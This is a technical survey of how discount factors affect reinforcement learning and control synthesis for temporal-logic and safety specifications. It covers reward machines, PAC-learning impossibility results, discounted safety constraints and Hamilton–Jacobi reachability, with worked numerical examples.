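In every finite MDP, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but no single γ below 1 is close enough for all finite MDPs. At γ = 0.999, a controller still takes a reward of 1 now over 0.0005 per step forever, and it still accepts the one-in-a-million chance of permanent loss. An engineer with a complete model can compute a safe threshold for γ from the number of states, the rewards and the transition probabilities. Without the probabilities, the threshold cannot be computed, which matters for controllers that learn by trial and error.

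As the discount factor γ approaches one, the classical verdicts return along with their faults. The value of the bit-matching game, γ/(2 − γ), tends to 1, and the safety value of the two-state chain tends to 0 for every positive failure probability. In the limit, a system that never fails and one that almost never fails therefore again get sharply different values. Delay also stops mattering, except that a Blackwell optimal policy still prefers the earlier of two otherwise equal successes.

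## Learning controllers for temporal specifications with discounted rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error in an MDP whose transition probabilities it does not know. After each action, it observes the next state and the reward. Most algorithms maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. A designer who instead wants to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula must find rewards that make the agent pursue that goal.

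Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) show in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* how hard this can be even for a simple task. An agent has to reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action takes the agent through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. With probability 1 − p, the other action reaches the goal without touching a bad state, but with probability p it traps the agent in a bad state forever. The second action is better for every p below 1, because the first always fails the task.

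Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, each step in a bad state incurs a penalty of r, and γ is 0.8. The first action incurs the penalty once. The second incurs an expected discounted penalty of pr/(1 − γ) = 5pr. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second action optimal. If p is 0.3, the penalty is 1.5r for the second action and r for the first, so no value of r makes the agent choose correctly. Penalizing only the first visit to a bad state would solve the problem, but the reward would then have to depend on whether the agent has already visited one.

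### From formula to reward

An automaton can supply this memory. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual pipeline:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts the traces satisfying it.
2. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton, whose states record where both of them are.
3. Attach rewards to the product so that a high total roughly means acceptance.
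4. Run a standard learning algorithm on the product.

For the task above, the automaton needs only three states: undecided, succeeded and failed. The agent can build the product without knowing the transition probabilities, because it can update the automaton each time it observes a new state.

Q-learning is a common choice for the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can obtain after taking that action in that state. After each action, it moves the corresponding estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate at the next state. For γ below 1, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

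The automaton and the rewards together form a reward machine, a finite automaton with a reward on every transition. The reward for an action can therefore depend on whatever the machine's state records about the past. A reward machine for reachability gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the target and 1 − γ at every step from then on. If the agent arrives at step k, the discounted sum is γ^k.

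Some formulas, such as "eventually always a, or eventually always b", require an automaton that guesses, because no finite prefix shows that the final stretch of a's or b's has begun. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) turns each possible guess into an extra action in the product. An agent cannot change a wrong guess during a run, but it can learn to guess better in the next one.

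### The risky action and the safe route

Suppose an agent can take a risky action that reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. It can also take a safe route that always reaches the goal in 20 steps. The safe route is better under the formula "eventually goal" because it succeeds with probability 1 rather than 0.9.

With the reward machine for reachability, the risky action is worth 0.9γ and the safe route is worth γ^20. The agent takes the safe route only if γ^19 exceeds 0.9, that is, if γ exceeds about 0.9945. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the risky action is worth 0.89 and the safe route 0.82. Q-learning then converges to the wrong policy however long it runs, because that policy maximises the discounted sum.

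The table gives the effective horizon at which the agent becomes willing to take the safe route.

| Length of the safe route | Risk of failure 0.1 | Risk 0.01 | Risk 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 180 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| 200 steps | 1,900 | 20,000 | 199,000 |
| 2,000 steps | 19,000 | 199,000 | 2 million |

The required horizon is roughly the number of extra steps divided by the risk they avoid. A designer who knew both numbers could use them to choose γ, but the agent has to learn because these numbers are unknown.

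### Why no fixed rewards work everywhere

Alur and colleagues prove that, even for plain reachability, no combination of discount factor and reward machine fixed in advance yields the right policy for all transition probabilities. The result also holds for rewards that depend on the entire history.

In the proof, the agent can either gamble or wait. Gambling reaches the goal immediately with probability p and otherwise fails permanently. Waiting takes the agent to a state from which it reaches the goal with probability q at each step. Suppose γ and the rewards are already fixed.

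- If p = 1 and q = 0, only the gamble reaches the goal. The rewards must therefore favour the gamble by some margin.
- Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together count for less than half this margin.
- Now make q positive, but so small that the agent will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, but its expected reward has hardly changed.
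- Lower p slightly below 1. The gamble still earns more, although it has become the worse way to reach the goal.

For γ = 0.9999 and p = 0.9, the agent with the simple machine for reachability gambles whenever q is below about 0.0009. A larger γ lowers this threshold. A similar proof covers safety.

Average rewards avoid this problem. If a machine gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has reached the goal, each policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the goal, however long it takes. But Alur and colleagues show that averages fail for "b infinitely often" if the machine's only input is the state labels, such as whether b holds, and the same machine has to work for every MDP. A trace on which b is rare can satisfy the formula and still have almost the same average as one on which b never holds. A policy that visits b constantly but has a small chance of failing can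 then have a higher average than one that visits b rarely and never fails.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A separate difficulty is how many samples the agent needs. A learning algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if, after a number of samples that can be computed in advance, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This number may depend on ε, δ, the specification and the size of the MDP, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

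*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has such a guarantee only if a fixed number of initial steps always decides whether it is true. The formula "a holds for the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually a" and "always a" do not.

Their basic example again has two actions. On each try, one leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a trap with probability p; otherwise nothing happens. The agent does not know which is which. Until something happens the actions look the same, so the agent can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible environments it guesses right no more than half the time. The probability that nothing happens in N tries is at least (1 − p)^N. To keep the chance of a bad policy below δ, the agent therefore needs

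N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number chosen in advance is always enough.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety and reachability. The cause is the same lack of robustness that led de Alfaro and colleagues to discounting. Under discounting, confusing a per-step failure probability of zero with one in a million does little harm. With γ = 0.99, the wrong choice lowers the discounted safety value by only 0.0001.

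This difference also limits any translation. Alur and colleagues consider reductions that may change both the MDP and the rewards, provided the agent takes at most one real step for each step in the new MDP. They prove that no such reduction from safety to discounted rewards guarantees that policies nearly optimal for the rewards are also nearly optimal for the formula.

Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. For instance, if the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, it can rule out an outcome with 99 per cent confidence after trying an action 459 times without seeing it. Yang and colleagues list other options, such as knowing how quickly the system settles into a steady state, or accepting a best-effort estimate whose error bound may be useless.

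### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues let the discount factor depend on the state. An accepting state of the product gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and has the discount factor γ_B. All other states give no reward and have a discount factor γ much closer to 1. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the value of every policy tends to its probability of satisfying the formula.

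This applies the idea behind Gimbert and Zielonka's priority-dependent factors to an agent that does not know the model. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. A policy that visits an accepting state every 100 steps then has a value of 0.91, whereas a single factor of 0.99999 would give it a normalised value of about 0.01.

They keep γ below 1 outside the accepting states because Q-learning with γ = 1 might settle on wrong values there. If all estimates start at 1 and the agent can circle forever among states that give no reward, updates with γ = 1 never lower the estimates for those states. With γ below 1, each update lowers them slightly.

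They tested the method on two small grids. A robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to either side with probability 0.1 each. In the first task, it had to reach one of two kinds of safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe cell. The automaton had 4 states and the product had 80. The shortest route had a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, the robot had learned a longer route that avoids unsafe cells with probability 1. At γ = 0.99999, avoiding a 0.2 risk justifies a detour of up to about 22,000 extra steps, so the discount factor was more than large enough for this grid.

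In the second task the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. The robot learned different routes for different stages of the task, including the shortest route to the adult when the baby was awake.

The guarantee holds only when γ is above a threshold. As Alur and colleagues emphasise, this threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, which is why the method does not contradict the impossibility result. With the two factors above, a policy certain to visit an accepting state every 1,000 steps has a value of only 0.50, so the agent would prefer a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 by staying in accepting states.

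Yang and colleagues tested this algorithm and others on their two-action example, using five values of p between 0.001 and 0.1 and sample counts between 10 and 100,000. They measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For every p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but the number needed to reach 0.9 rose steeply as p fell. Someone using the algorithm in a new environment cannot know how many samples it will need.

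### Average rewards and a sequence of discount factors

An agent that may keep learning forever can have a weaker guarantee, that its policies approach the optimum in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives this guarantee for every omega-regular property by translating the property into average rewards.

They first show that the rewards need memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same average reward as one that never visits. A reward machine that records whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once distinguishes these cases by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

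Properties such as "b infinitely often" are harder to handle, because rewarding each visit to b would penalise rare visits. The machine of Le and colleagues instead rewards the agent for following a routine that is certain to keep satisfying the property. The routine is a set of product states with one prescribed action for each. These actions keep the agent in the set and return it to each state again and again. If the set contains an accepting state and no forbidden one, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it follows the routine, whether it visits b every 2 steps or every 10,000.

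Rewarding the agent just for being in a suitable region would not work, because the agent could circle in a part of the region that avoids b. The machine has to read states and actions to recognise the routine, so the earlier impossibility result for averages, which concerns machines that read only labels, does not apply to it.

Le and colleagues' algorithm learns the average-reward policy by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems whose factors tend to 1. These factors eventually exceed the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy also maximises the average reward, so the algorithm does not need its value as an input. Le and colleagues describe their convergence proof as the first for average rewards that makes no assumptions about the structure of the MDP. In the risky-route example, the agent might start with γ = 0.9 and prefer the risky action,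 then switch to the safe route once γ exceeds 0.9945, but it cannot tell whether it will have to switch again.

### Guessing the smallest probability

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (May 2026), Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues object that discount factors give little indication of when the agent will find the optimal policy, and note that the method of Le and colleagues has no implementation. Their own algorithm does not use discounting. It focuses on reachability because every omega-regular property on an MDP reduces to reaching a suitable set of states.

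PAC learning becomes possible once the agent knows the smallest nonzero transition probability, so at stage k the algorithm assumes that this probability is at least 2^(−k). It sets the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to 2^(−k) as well. It then simulates the MDP, estimates the transition probabilities, computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each state, and picks a policy. The assumption may be wrong at early stages, but it is correct from some stage onwards.

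An MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the second best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies. This is stronger than convergence in value, which allows every policy in the sequence to be slightly suboptimal.

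The worst-case bounds are far from practical. For 20 states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the guaranteed gap is about 10^(−116), and the permitted error does not shrink to that size until stage 386. Even at stage 2, under the conservative bound, the rarest transition may appear in as few as one in 10^18 simulations.

A modified, more practical version of the algorithm did much better in experiments. Palasamudram and colleagues ran it ten times on each of nine standard verification benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours on one processor core. Policy quality stopped changing at a median of stage 2 and an average of stage 2.3. On the dining philosophers, a classic resource-sharing problem, the policy was optimal from stage 2, although the bounds on its value began to converge only around stage 16. The Zeroconf benchmark is a weak test because the best probability of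 reaching its target is 0, so every policy is optimal.

An agent in a new environment still can't always determine when it has passed the decisive stage, because the impossibility result for PAC guarantees rules out any method that could.

### Operators that expire

The remaining option is to change the specification so that it no longer depends on the distant future. Littman and colleagues do this with geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each temporal operator expires at random, remaining active after each step with probability γ. "Eventually p" requires p to happen before the operator expires, and "always p" requires p to hold until the operator expires. For a single operator, the probability of satisfying the specification is therefore the usual discounted value.

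To learn a policy, one translates the formula into a small MDP with an accepting and a rejecting state, in which operators expire at random times. One then combines this MDP with the environment and gives a reward of 1 for acceptance. In the earlier example with bad states, the second action is optimal under the formula "no bad state until the goal" for every p below 1, since the first action can never satisfy the formula.

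In one example of a multi-part task, an agent on a 25-cell grid must reach a red cell without touching blue, and then reach a green cell. Each move has a 0.02 probability of going in another direction. The combined MDP has 98 states. With a blue wall between red and green, the optimal policy goes around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, because blue is forbidden only until the agent reaches red.

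Under GLTL, the short-sighted choice in the risky-route example is correct. If γ is 0.99, the operator has a 0.82 probability of lasting the 20 steps of the safe route, while the risky action has a 0.89 probability of succeeding before the operator expires. The risky action therefore maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification, but the designer still has to decide whether a γ of 0.99 fits the task.

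Nested formulas are harder to interpret because the translation follows one attempt to satisfy an inner formula at a time and starts another only if that one fails. It can therefore miss an attempt that would have started in the meantime and succeeded.

### Learning from discounted LTL

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses the logic of Almagor and colleagues, which defines nesting precisely. It requires every temporal operator, including "next", to have an exponential discount below 1. The agent maximises the expected value of the formula.

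Policies for discounted LTL can be learned with a PAC guarantee without any knowledge of the transition probabilities. If γ is the largest discount factor in the formula, two traces that agree for log ε/log γ steps have values within ε of each other. The agent can therefore treat the task as ending after that many steps. It records the whole history of labels, evaluates the formula at the end, and receives the result as its reward. Existing PAC algorithms for tasks of fixed length then yield a policy whose value is within 2ε of the best.

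The guarantee shows that learning is possible, but not that it is efficient. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the agent has to look 230 steps ahead. Even with a single basic predicate, there are 2^230 (about 10^69) different histories of that length.

If all operators have the same discount factor, Alur and colleagues can avoid recording histories. They build a reward machine whose discounted sum equals the value of the formula on every trace. Each machine pays between 0 and 1 − γ per step, so its total lies between 0 and 1. They build it up from the parts of the formula:

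- For a basic predicate p, the machine pays 1 − γ at every step if p holds at the first position, and otherwise nothing.
- For ¬φ, it pays 1 − γ minus whatever the machine for φ would pay.
- For "next φ", it pays nothing for one step and then starts the machine for φ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, it runs both machines and pays just enough to keep its total equal to the larger of the two.
- For "eventually φ", it starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and treats the copies as one long "or".

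"Until" combines the last two ideas with a minimum over the steps before the event.

To handle "or", the machine must store how far one total is ahead of the other. It measures this gap in units of the current step, as Boker and Henzinger do for discounted-sum automata. For example, with "p, or next q", γ = 0.9, and a trace where p holds at step 0 and q at step 1, the machine for p receives a reward of 0.1 at step 0 and the machine for "next q" receives nothing. Both then receive 0.1 at every step, so the gap changes only because each step divides it by 0.9. After 22 steps the gap exceeds 1, which is more than the "next q" machine can make up, so the combined machine stops tracking that machine.

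In a general discounted-sum automaton, the gap is guaranteed to take finitely many values only if 1/γ is an integer, which rules out long horizons. The reward machines for discounted LTL avoid this restriction because every transition within a loop gives the same reward, either 0 or 1 − γ. While both machines are in loops, the gap either stays at 0 or moves out of range after finitely many steps. The construction therefore works for any discount factor, including γ = 0.99, and any algorithm for discounted rewards can learn on the product.

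If a formula uses different discount factors, a finite-state controller may not be enough. Consider F_0.9 G_0.99 a ∧ F_0.99 b. An agent waits a random number of steps, k, until a begins to hold. It then chooses how many steps, m, to let a continue before moving permanently to b. The value is the smaller of 0.9^k(1 − 0.99^m) and 0.99^(k+m). The best m is about 127 for k = 10, 475 for k = 50, and 948 for k = 100, so the agent has to remember k, which can be arbitrarily large. If all the discount factors are 0.99, both terms contain the same factor 0.99^k, and the best m is 69 for every k.

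| Specification | Is finite memory always enough for an optimal policy? | Algorithm for an optimal policy in a known MDP | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine, discounted sum | yes | yes | yes |
| LTL | yes | yes | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, one factor | yes | yes | yes |
| Discounted LTL, several factors | no | open as of 2023 | yes |

For any given error, some finite-memory policy comes close enough to the optimum, which is why learning remains possible in the last row.

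Requiring a single discount factor excludes some specifications that engineers need. One example is a discounted "eventually" inside an ordinary "always", which requires a server to respond quickly for as long as it runs. Because the "always" is undiscounted, the learning guarantee would no longer hold. Giving "always" a discount factor very close to 1 keeps the guarantee but brings back the problem of memory.

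## Delayed failures and the choice of discount factor

A system can satisfy a discounted specification even if it is certain to fail. Suppose a server's controller can skip the cleanup of its log files. Skipping earns a reward of 1 now, but k steps later the disk fills and the server crashes, which carries a penalty of 1,000. With discount factor γ, skipping has a positive discounted value if 1,000γ^k is below 1, which happens when k exceeds ln 1,000 / ln(1/γ). The table gives the smallest delay at which the gain of 1 outweighs the loss.

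| γ | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 steps | 132 steps |
| 0.99 | 688 steps | 1,375 steps |
| 0.999 | 6,905 steps | 13,809 steps |

Raising the penalty is a weak remedy because the delay grows with the logarithm of the loss, so a loss a thousand times as large only doubles the delay. To deter the controller from causing a crash 1,000 steps away, the penalty must exceed about 23,000 at γ = 0.99 and about 6 × 10^45 at γ = 0.9. Without an upper limit on the delay, an engineer cannot choose a penalty that is sure to be large enough.

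A steady gain makes the failure even easier to outweigh. Suppose one mode of the server earns 0.9 per step forever, while another earns 1 per step until it crashes, loses 1,000 and earns nothing more. At γ = 0.99, the second mode has the higher discounted total if the crash comes at step 468 or later.

The discounted loss from the crash grows as the crash approaches. When the controller skips the cleanup, the crash is 688 steps away and, at γ = 0.99, counts as a loss of 0.99. When only 100 steps remain, it counts as a loss of 366. An engineer who repeated the check at that point would reject the server, but by then it may be too late to prevent the crash.

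### Discounted constraints and the probability of failure

One way to prevent rewards from offsetting failures is to limit failures separately. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a limit δ. If the first failure has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, a first failure at step k adds γ^k to the discounted cost.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that this constraint limits a weighted average of failure probabilities over all horizons, where the probability of failing by step h has weight (1 − γ)γ^h. In terms of random stopping, the constraint limits the probability that the system fails before it stops.

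A policy that fails with probability 0.0001 at each step has an expected discounted cost of 0.0098 at γ = 0.99, so it satisfies a limit of 0.01. Its probability of failing is 1 per cent within 100 steps, 10 per cent within 1,000 and 63 per cent within 10,000, and over an endless run it is certain to fail.

Guarantees for learning algorithms can have the same weakness. Wagener and colleagues' algorithm switches to a backup policy whenever the agent proposes an action that looks too risky. They prove that the final policy's discounted failure cost exceeds the backup's by at most the error of the learning algorithm. If the backup is perfectly safe and the error is 0.01, this guarantee still allows the policy that fails once in 10,000 steps.

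For runs of a fixed length, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the difference between the two kinds of constraint. A robot runs from step 0 to step T, and each step in an unsafe state costs 1. The designer wants the probability of ever being unsafe to be at most δ, and limits the expected discounted cost to δ times the average weight of a step. The true probability is then at most δκ, where

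κ = (1 + γ^(−1) + γ^(−2) + … + γ^(−T)) / (T + 1).

For δ = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Last step T | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.0105 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 0.017 | 0.0105 |

In the lower left cell the formula gives 23, which does not restrict a probability. The constraint itself is weak with these numbers, since a robot that is certain to collide at step 688 and safe at every other step satisfies it.

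Mestres and colleagues divide the limit by κ, which reduces the total discounted cost allowed to δγ^T. This guarantees the intended failure probability for any γ, but it can be very strict. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, a one in 2.3 million chance of being unsafe at the first step is enough to reach the reduced limit. They still discount the cost because discounting worked better in their experiments training controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Even without discounting, their constraint is stricter than necessary, because a robot that spends 50 steps in an unsafe state incurs the cost 50 times.

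*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) contains a similar result for treatment policies. There, a discounted constraint is conservative if γ is high enough and the horizon is short enough, though part of the argument is heuristic.

### The discounted safety equation

Engineers who design controllers for robots and aircraft often measure how close a system comes to failing. Let g(s) be the safety margin of a state, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the controller does its best to keep that margin large. A positive value means that the controller can keep the system safe forever. The value satisfies

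V(s) = min(g(s), max V(s′)),

where the maximum is over the states s′ that the controller can reach next. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes this value for systems with continuous states, usually on a grid. According to Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, this is practical only up to about five continuous state variables, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning for larger systems.

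The equation is unsuitable for learning because it has too many solutions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that any constant below all the margins solves it. Value iteration finds the right solution if it starts from g, but a learning algorithm starts from arbitrary estimates and may converge to a wrong one.

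Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore used a discounted equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min(g(s), max V(s′))

With probability 1 − γ, the process stops now and the smallest margin is the present one. Otherwise the original equation applies. The new equation is a contraction, so it has a single solution, and learning can start from any estimates. Fisac and colleagues used it to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

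With discounting, a positive value no longer guarantees safety. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in k steps, and the margin is 1 until then and −1 afterwards. The discounted value is 1 − 2γ^k. At γ = 0.99, it is −0.81 when the crash is 10 steps away, but it becomes positive at 69 steps and reaches 0.27 at 100. A controller that uses only the sign to judge safety can therefore enter a state from which it cannot avoid the crash. Milder failures are even easier to miss. If the margin falls only to −0.1, the value is already positive 10 steps before the failure.

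In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much warning the discounted equation gives before a simulated humanoid robot falls or collides. They raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. On average, the learned values gave a warning for about 22 per cent of the time between the start of an episode and the failure. The learned values also classified between 49 and 60 per cent of the doomed states as safe. A method that looks ahead 100 steps on average before relying on its own estimates gave a warning for at least 98 per cent of that time.

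Chen and colleagues blame one-step updates, which carry information about a failure back only one step at a time. Their experiment does not separate this cause from discounting. They call their one-step variant, which scored between 22 and 26 per cent, undiscounted. However, it drops the next state's estimate with probability 0.01, which makes it algebraically identical to the discounted equation with γ = 0.99.

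On a real robot, the discounted equation gave 62 per cent of the possible warning time for falls and 14 per cent for collisions. The longer lookahead gave 81 and 74 per cent. A two-step lookahead did best for falls, at 84 per cent, possibly because noisy sensors make long predictions unreliable.

### Recovering the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, since the discounted value then approaches the true one. But training has to stop at some γ below 1, so the final values can still miss failures beyond a certain delay.

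Akametalu and colleagues instead change the threshold. For a related discounted value, they prove that every state with a value of at most 0 is unsafe, but that some unsafe states may have positive values. If the largest possible margin is 1 and the closest approach to failure always comes within n steps, treating every state with a value of at most 1 − γ^n as unsafe catches all the unsafe states but also causes false alarms. For n = 200, the threshold is 0.87 at γ = 0.99, so a state with a permanent margin of 0.5 counts as unsafe. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is 0.18. The method also requires the engineer to know n.

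Changing the task can keep the error from compromising safety. Hsu and colleagues require the system to reach a target without failing on the way. If the process stops before the system gets there, the attempt counts as unsuccessful, so discounting can only make a state look worse. They prove that, for every γ, the system can succeed from every state in the set given by the exact discounted solution, and that this set grows as γ rises. Suppose the system is k steps from the target, with margins of 1 and −1 as before. At γ = 0.99, the set includes the system's state only if k is at most 68. A state 100 steps away is excluded even if the route is safe, which reduces performance but not safety.

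This guarantee does not cover errors in a neural network. Hsu and colleagues measured the rate of false successes, which is the share of states predicted by the network to be successful, or nearly so, that ended in failure under the learned policy. The rate was 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two simulated cars and 20 per cent for a lunar lander. Hsu and colleagues therefore simulate the learned policy from the current state before trusting it. With an accurate simulator, this eliminates false successes.

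A further remedy is to discount without changing the sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the margin at each step by its weight and take the smallest result. They work out the case of reaching a target and note that avoiding a failure is analogous. In discrete time, the equation for avoiding failure is

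V(s) = min(g(s), γ max V(s′)).

The doomed state now has value −γ^k, which is negative for every k. A state from which the controller can stay safe has value 0, because the discounted margins shrink towards 0 over an endless run. The test for a doomed state is therefore whether its value is strictly negative. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their equation is a contraction and that its solution identifies exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe.

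A distant failure barely changes the value. At γ = 0.99, a state 688 steps from failure has a value within 0.001 of a safe state's, so an approximation error of 0.001 can hide the failure. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) addresses this by computing upper and lower bounds on a similar value. A controller can then treat every state with a negative lower bound as unsafe, which catches all unsafe states but may also exclude some safe ones.

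A correct sign also does not determine probabilities. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns the value γ^k to a safe arrival at a base set at step k. With or without discounting, a state's value is positive exactly when there is some chance of arriving safely from it. But at γ = 0.99, a certain safe arrival after 500 steps has the same value, 0.0066, as an immediate one with probability 0.0066.

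### Setting γ

If a system has a constant probability h of ending at each step, the natural choice is γ = 1 − h. A drone that runs at 50 steps per second and flies missions averaging 20 minutes has an average lifetime of 60,000 steps, which gives a γ of about 0.99998. If every mission lasts exactly 20 minutes, a horizon of 60,000 equally weighted steps fits better.

The rate must describe events that end the need for the system, such as retirement or the end of a mission. If an engineer instead uses the rate of the failures that the specification should prevent, an unreliable system gets a shorter horizon and so a more lenient check. Discounting a failure also requires that its harm end when the system does. If a server leaks passwords in its last week of service, the damage continues after the server is replaced, so the planned replacement does not justify discounting the leak.

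Some declines in value should not be included in the discount factor γ. In *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, Dohmen and Trivedi (2023) consider a car dealer who may go out of business at any step and whose cars each keep a share d of their value per step. They prove that if the dealer maximises the discounted sum of the stock's value over time, depreciation multiplies the value of every policy by the same constant, 1/(1 − γd). Depreciation therefore does not change which policy is best, and combining γ and d into one lower discount factor would wrongly shorten the horizon.

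Where no real rate exists, an engineer can start by choosing how much weight a delayed event should have. A weight of w at step n gives the discount factor γ = w^(1/n). The table shows three choices for an event 10,000 steps away.

| Weight at step 10,000 | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99931 | 1,450 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.99993 | 14,400 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.999999 | 995,000 steps |

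The discount factor in the first row is the smallest at which a delayed loss of 1,000 offsets a gain of 1 now. With the factor in the last row, the distant event counts almost as much as a present one, but value iteration needs several hundred times as many rounds as in the first row.

An engineer should work in units of seconds when making these choices, then convert to steps. A γ of 0.99 has a half-life of 69 seconds at one step per second, but only 0.69 seconds at 100 steps per second. Speeding up the controller from the first rate to the second without changing γ reduces the weight of a failure 30 seconds away from 0.74 to about 10^(−13). To keep the old half-life, γ has to rise to 0.99^(0.01), or about 0.9999.

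Akametalu and colleagues avoid the problem by basing the discount on elapsed time. They set γ = e^(−rΔt), where r is the discount rate per second and Δt is the length of a step. In their formula for discounted sums, they also multiply each step's reward by Δt, because otherwise a controller with shorter steps would collect more reward per second for the same behaviour.

### Plans that a controller abandons

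All these methods assume exponential weights. Other weights, such as 1/(i + 1) for an event i steps ahead, can make a controller deviate from its original plan.

Suppose a server needs a backup that carries a penalty of 1, and each step of waiting adds a penalty of 0.4 for expected data loss. With the weights 1/(i + 1), backing up now gives a total penalty of 1. Waiting one step gives 0.4 for the wait plus 0.5 for the backup, or 0.9, and waiting two steps gives 0.93. The best plan is therefore to back up at the next step. But a controller that replans at every step gets the same totals each time, so it keeps postponing the backup and never makes it, even though waiting forever has an infinite total penalty under the same weights.

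With exponential weights, the best plan is either to make the backup at once or never to make it. The controller makes it at once when γ is above 0.6 and never makes it when γ is below 0.6. Never making the backup may be unwise, but it is consistent with the controller's original plan. As in discounted games, the order of two plans stays the same as time passes.

The inconsistency arises when the controller replans and measures delays from the current step. If it computes its plan once and follows it, or keeps measuring delays from the original start, the plan remains the best one. Engineers who are unsure of the hazard rate can run into this problem. If every γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average weight of an event i steps ahead is 1/(i + 1). But a system that has survived j steps probably has a low hazard rate. Taking this into account changes the weight to (j + 1)/(j + i + 1),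 and the order of two plans no longer changes with time.

### Discounting safety or only performance

The case for discounting safety is strongest when every step carries some risk. Discounting then distinguishes a system that fails once in 10,000 steps from one that fails once in a million, although both are certain to fail eventually. It is also robust to small errors in the model and matches the finite lifetime of a real machine.

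However, the undiscounted probability of failing within a stated lifetime also distinguishes the two systems. Over 10,000 steps, it is 63 per cent for the first and 1 per cent for the second. Late failures within that lifetime count as much as early ones, and an engineer can state a limit on this probability without choosing γ.

Computability is a good reason to discount when a controller has to learn in an unknown environment or when the state space is continuous, but a poor one when the model is known and finite. In a known finite model, an algorithm can start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove those from which the controller cannot guarantee staying in the set. With n states, it finishes after at most n rounds, however long a failure takes to develop.

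For such models, hard safety requirements are better left undiscounted. The designer first removes the moves that could break the requirement and then maximises the reward using the remaining moves, as in games that combine a temporal goal with a discounted reward. No reward can then offset a failure, and a poor choice of γ affects only performance.

Wen and Topcu (2015) add in *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* that the controller should perform well from every state, not just the initial one. In their example, a system waits in a state that it leaves with probability 0.001 per step. It then receives a reward of 1 per step while the controller keeps it in a working state, but the temporal goal requires it to return to the waiting state infinitely often.

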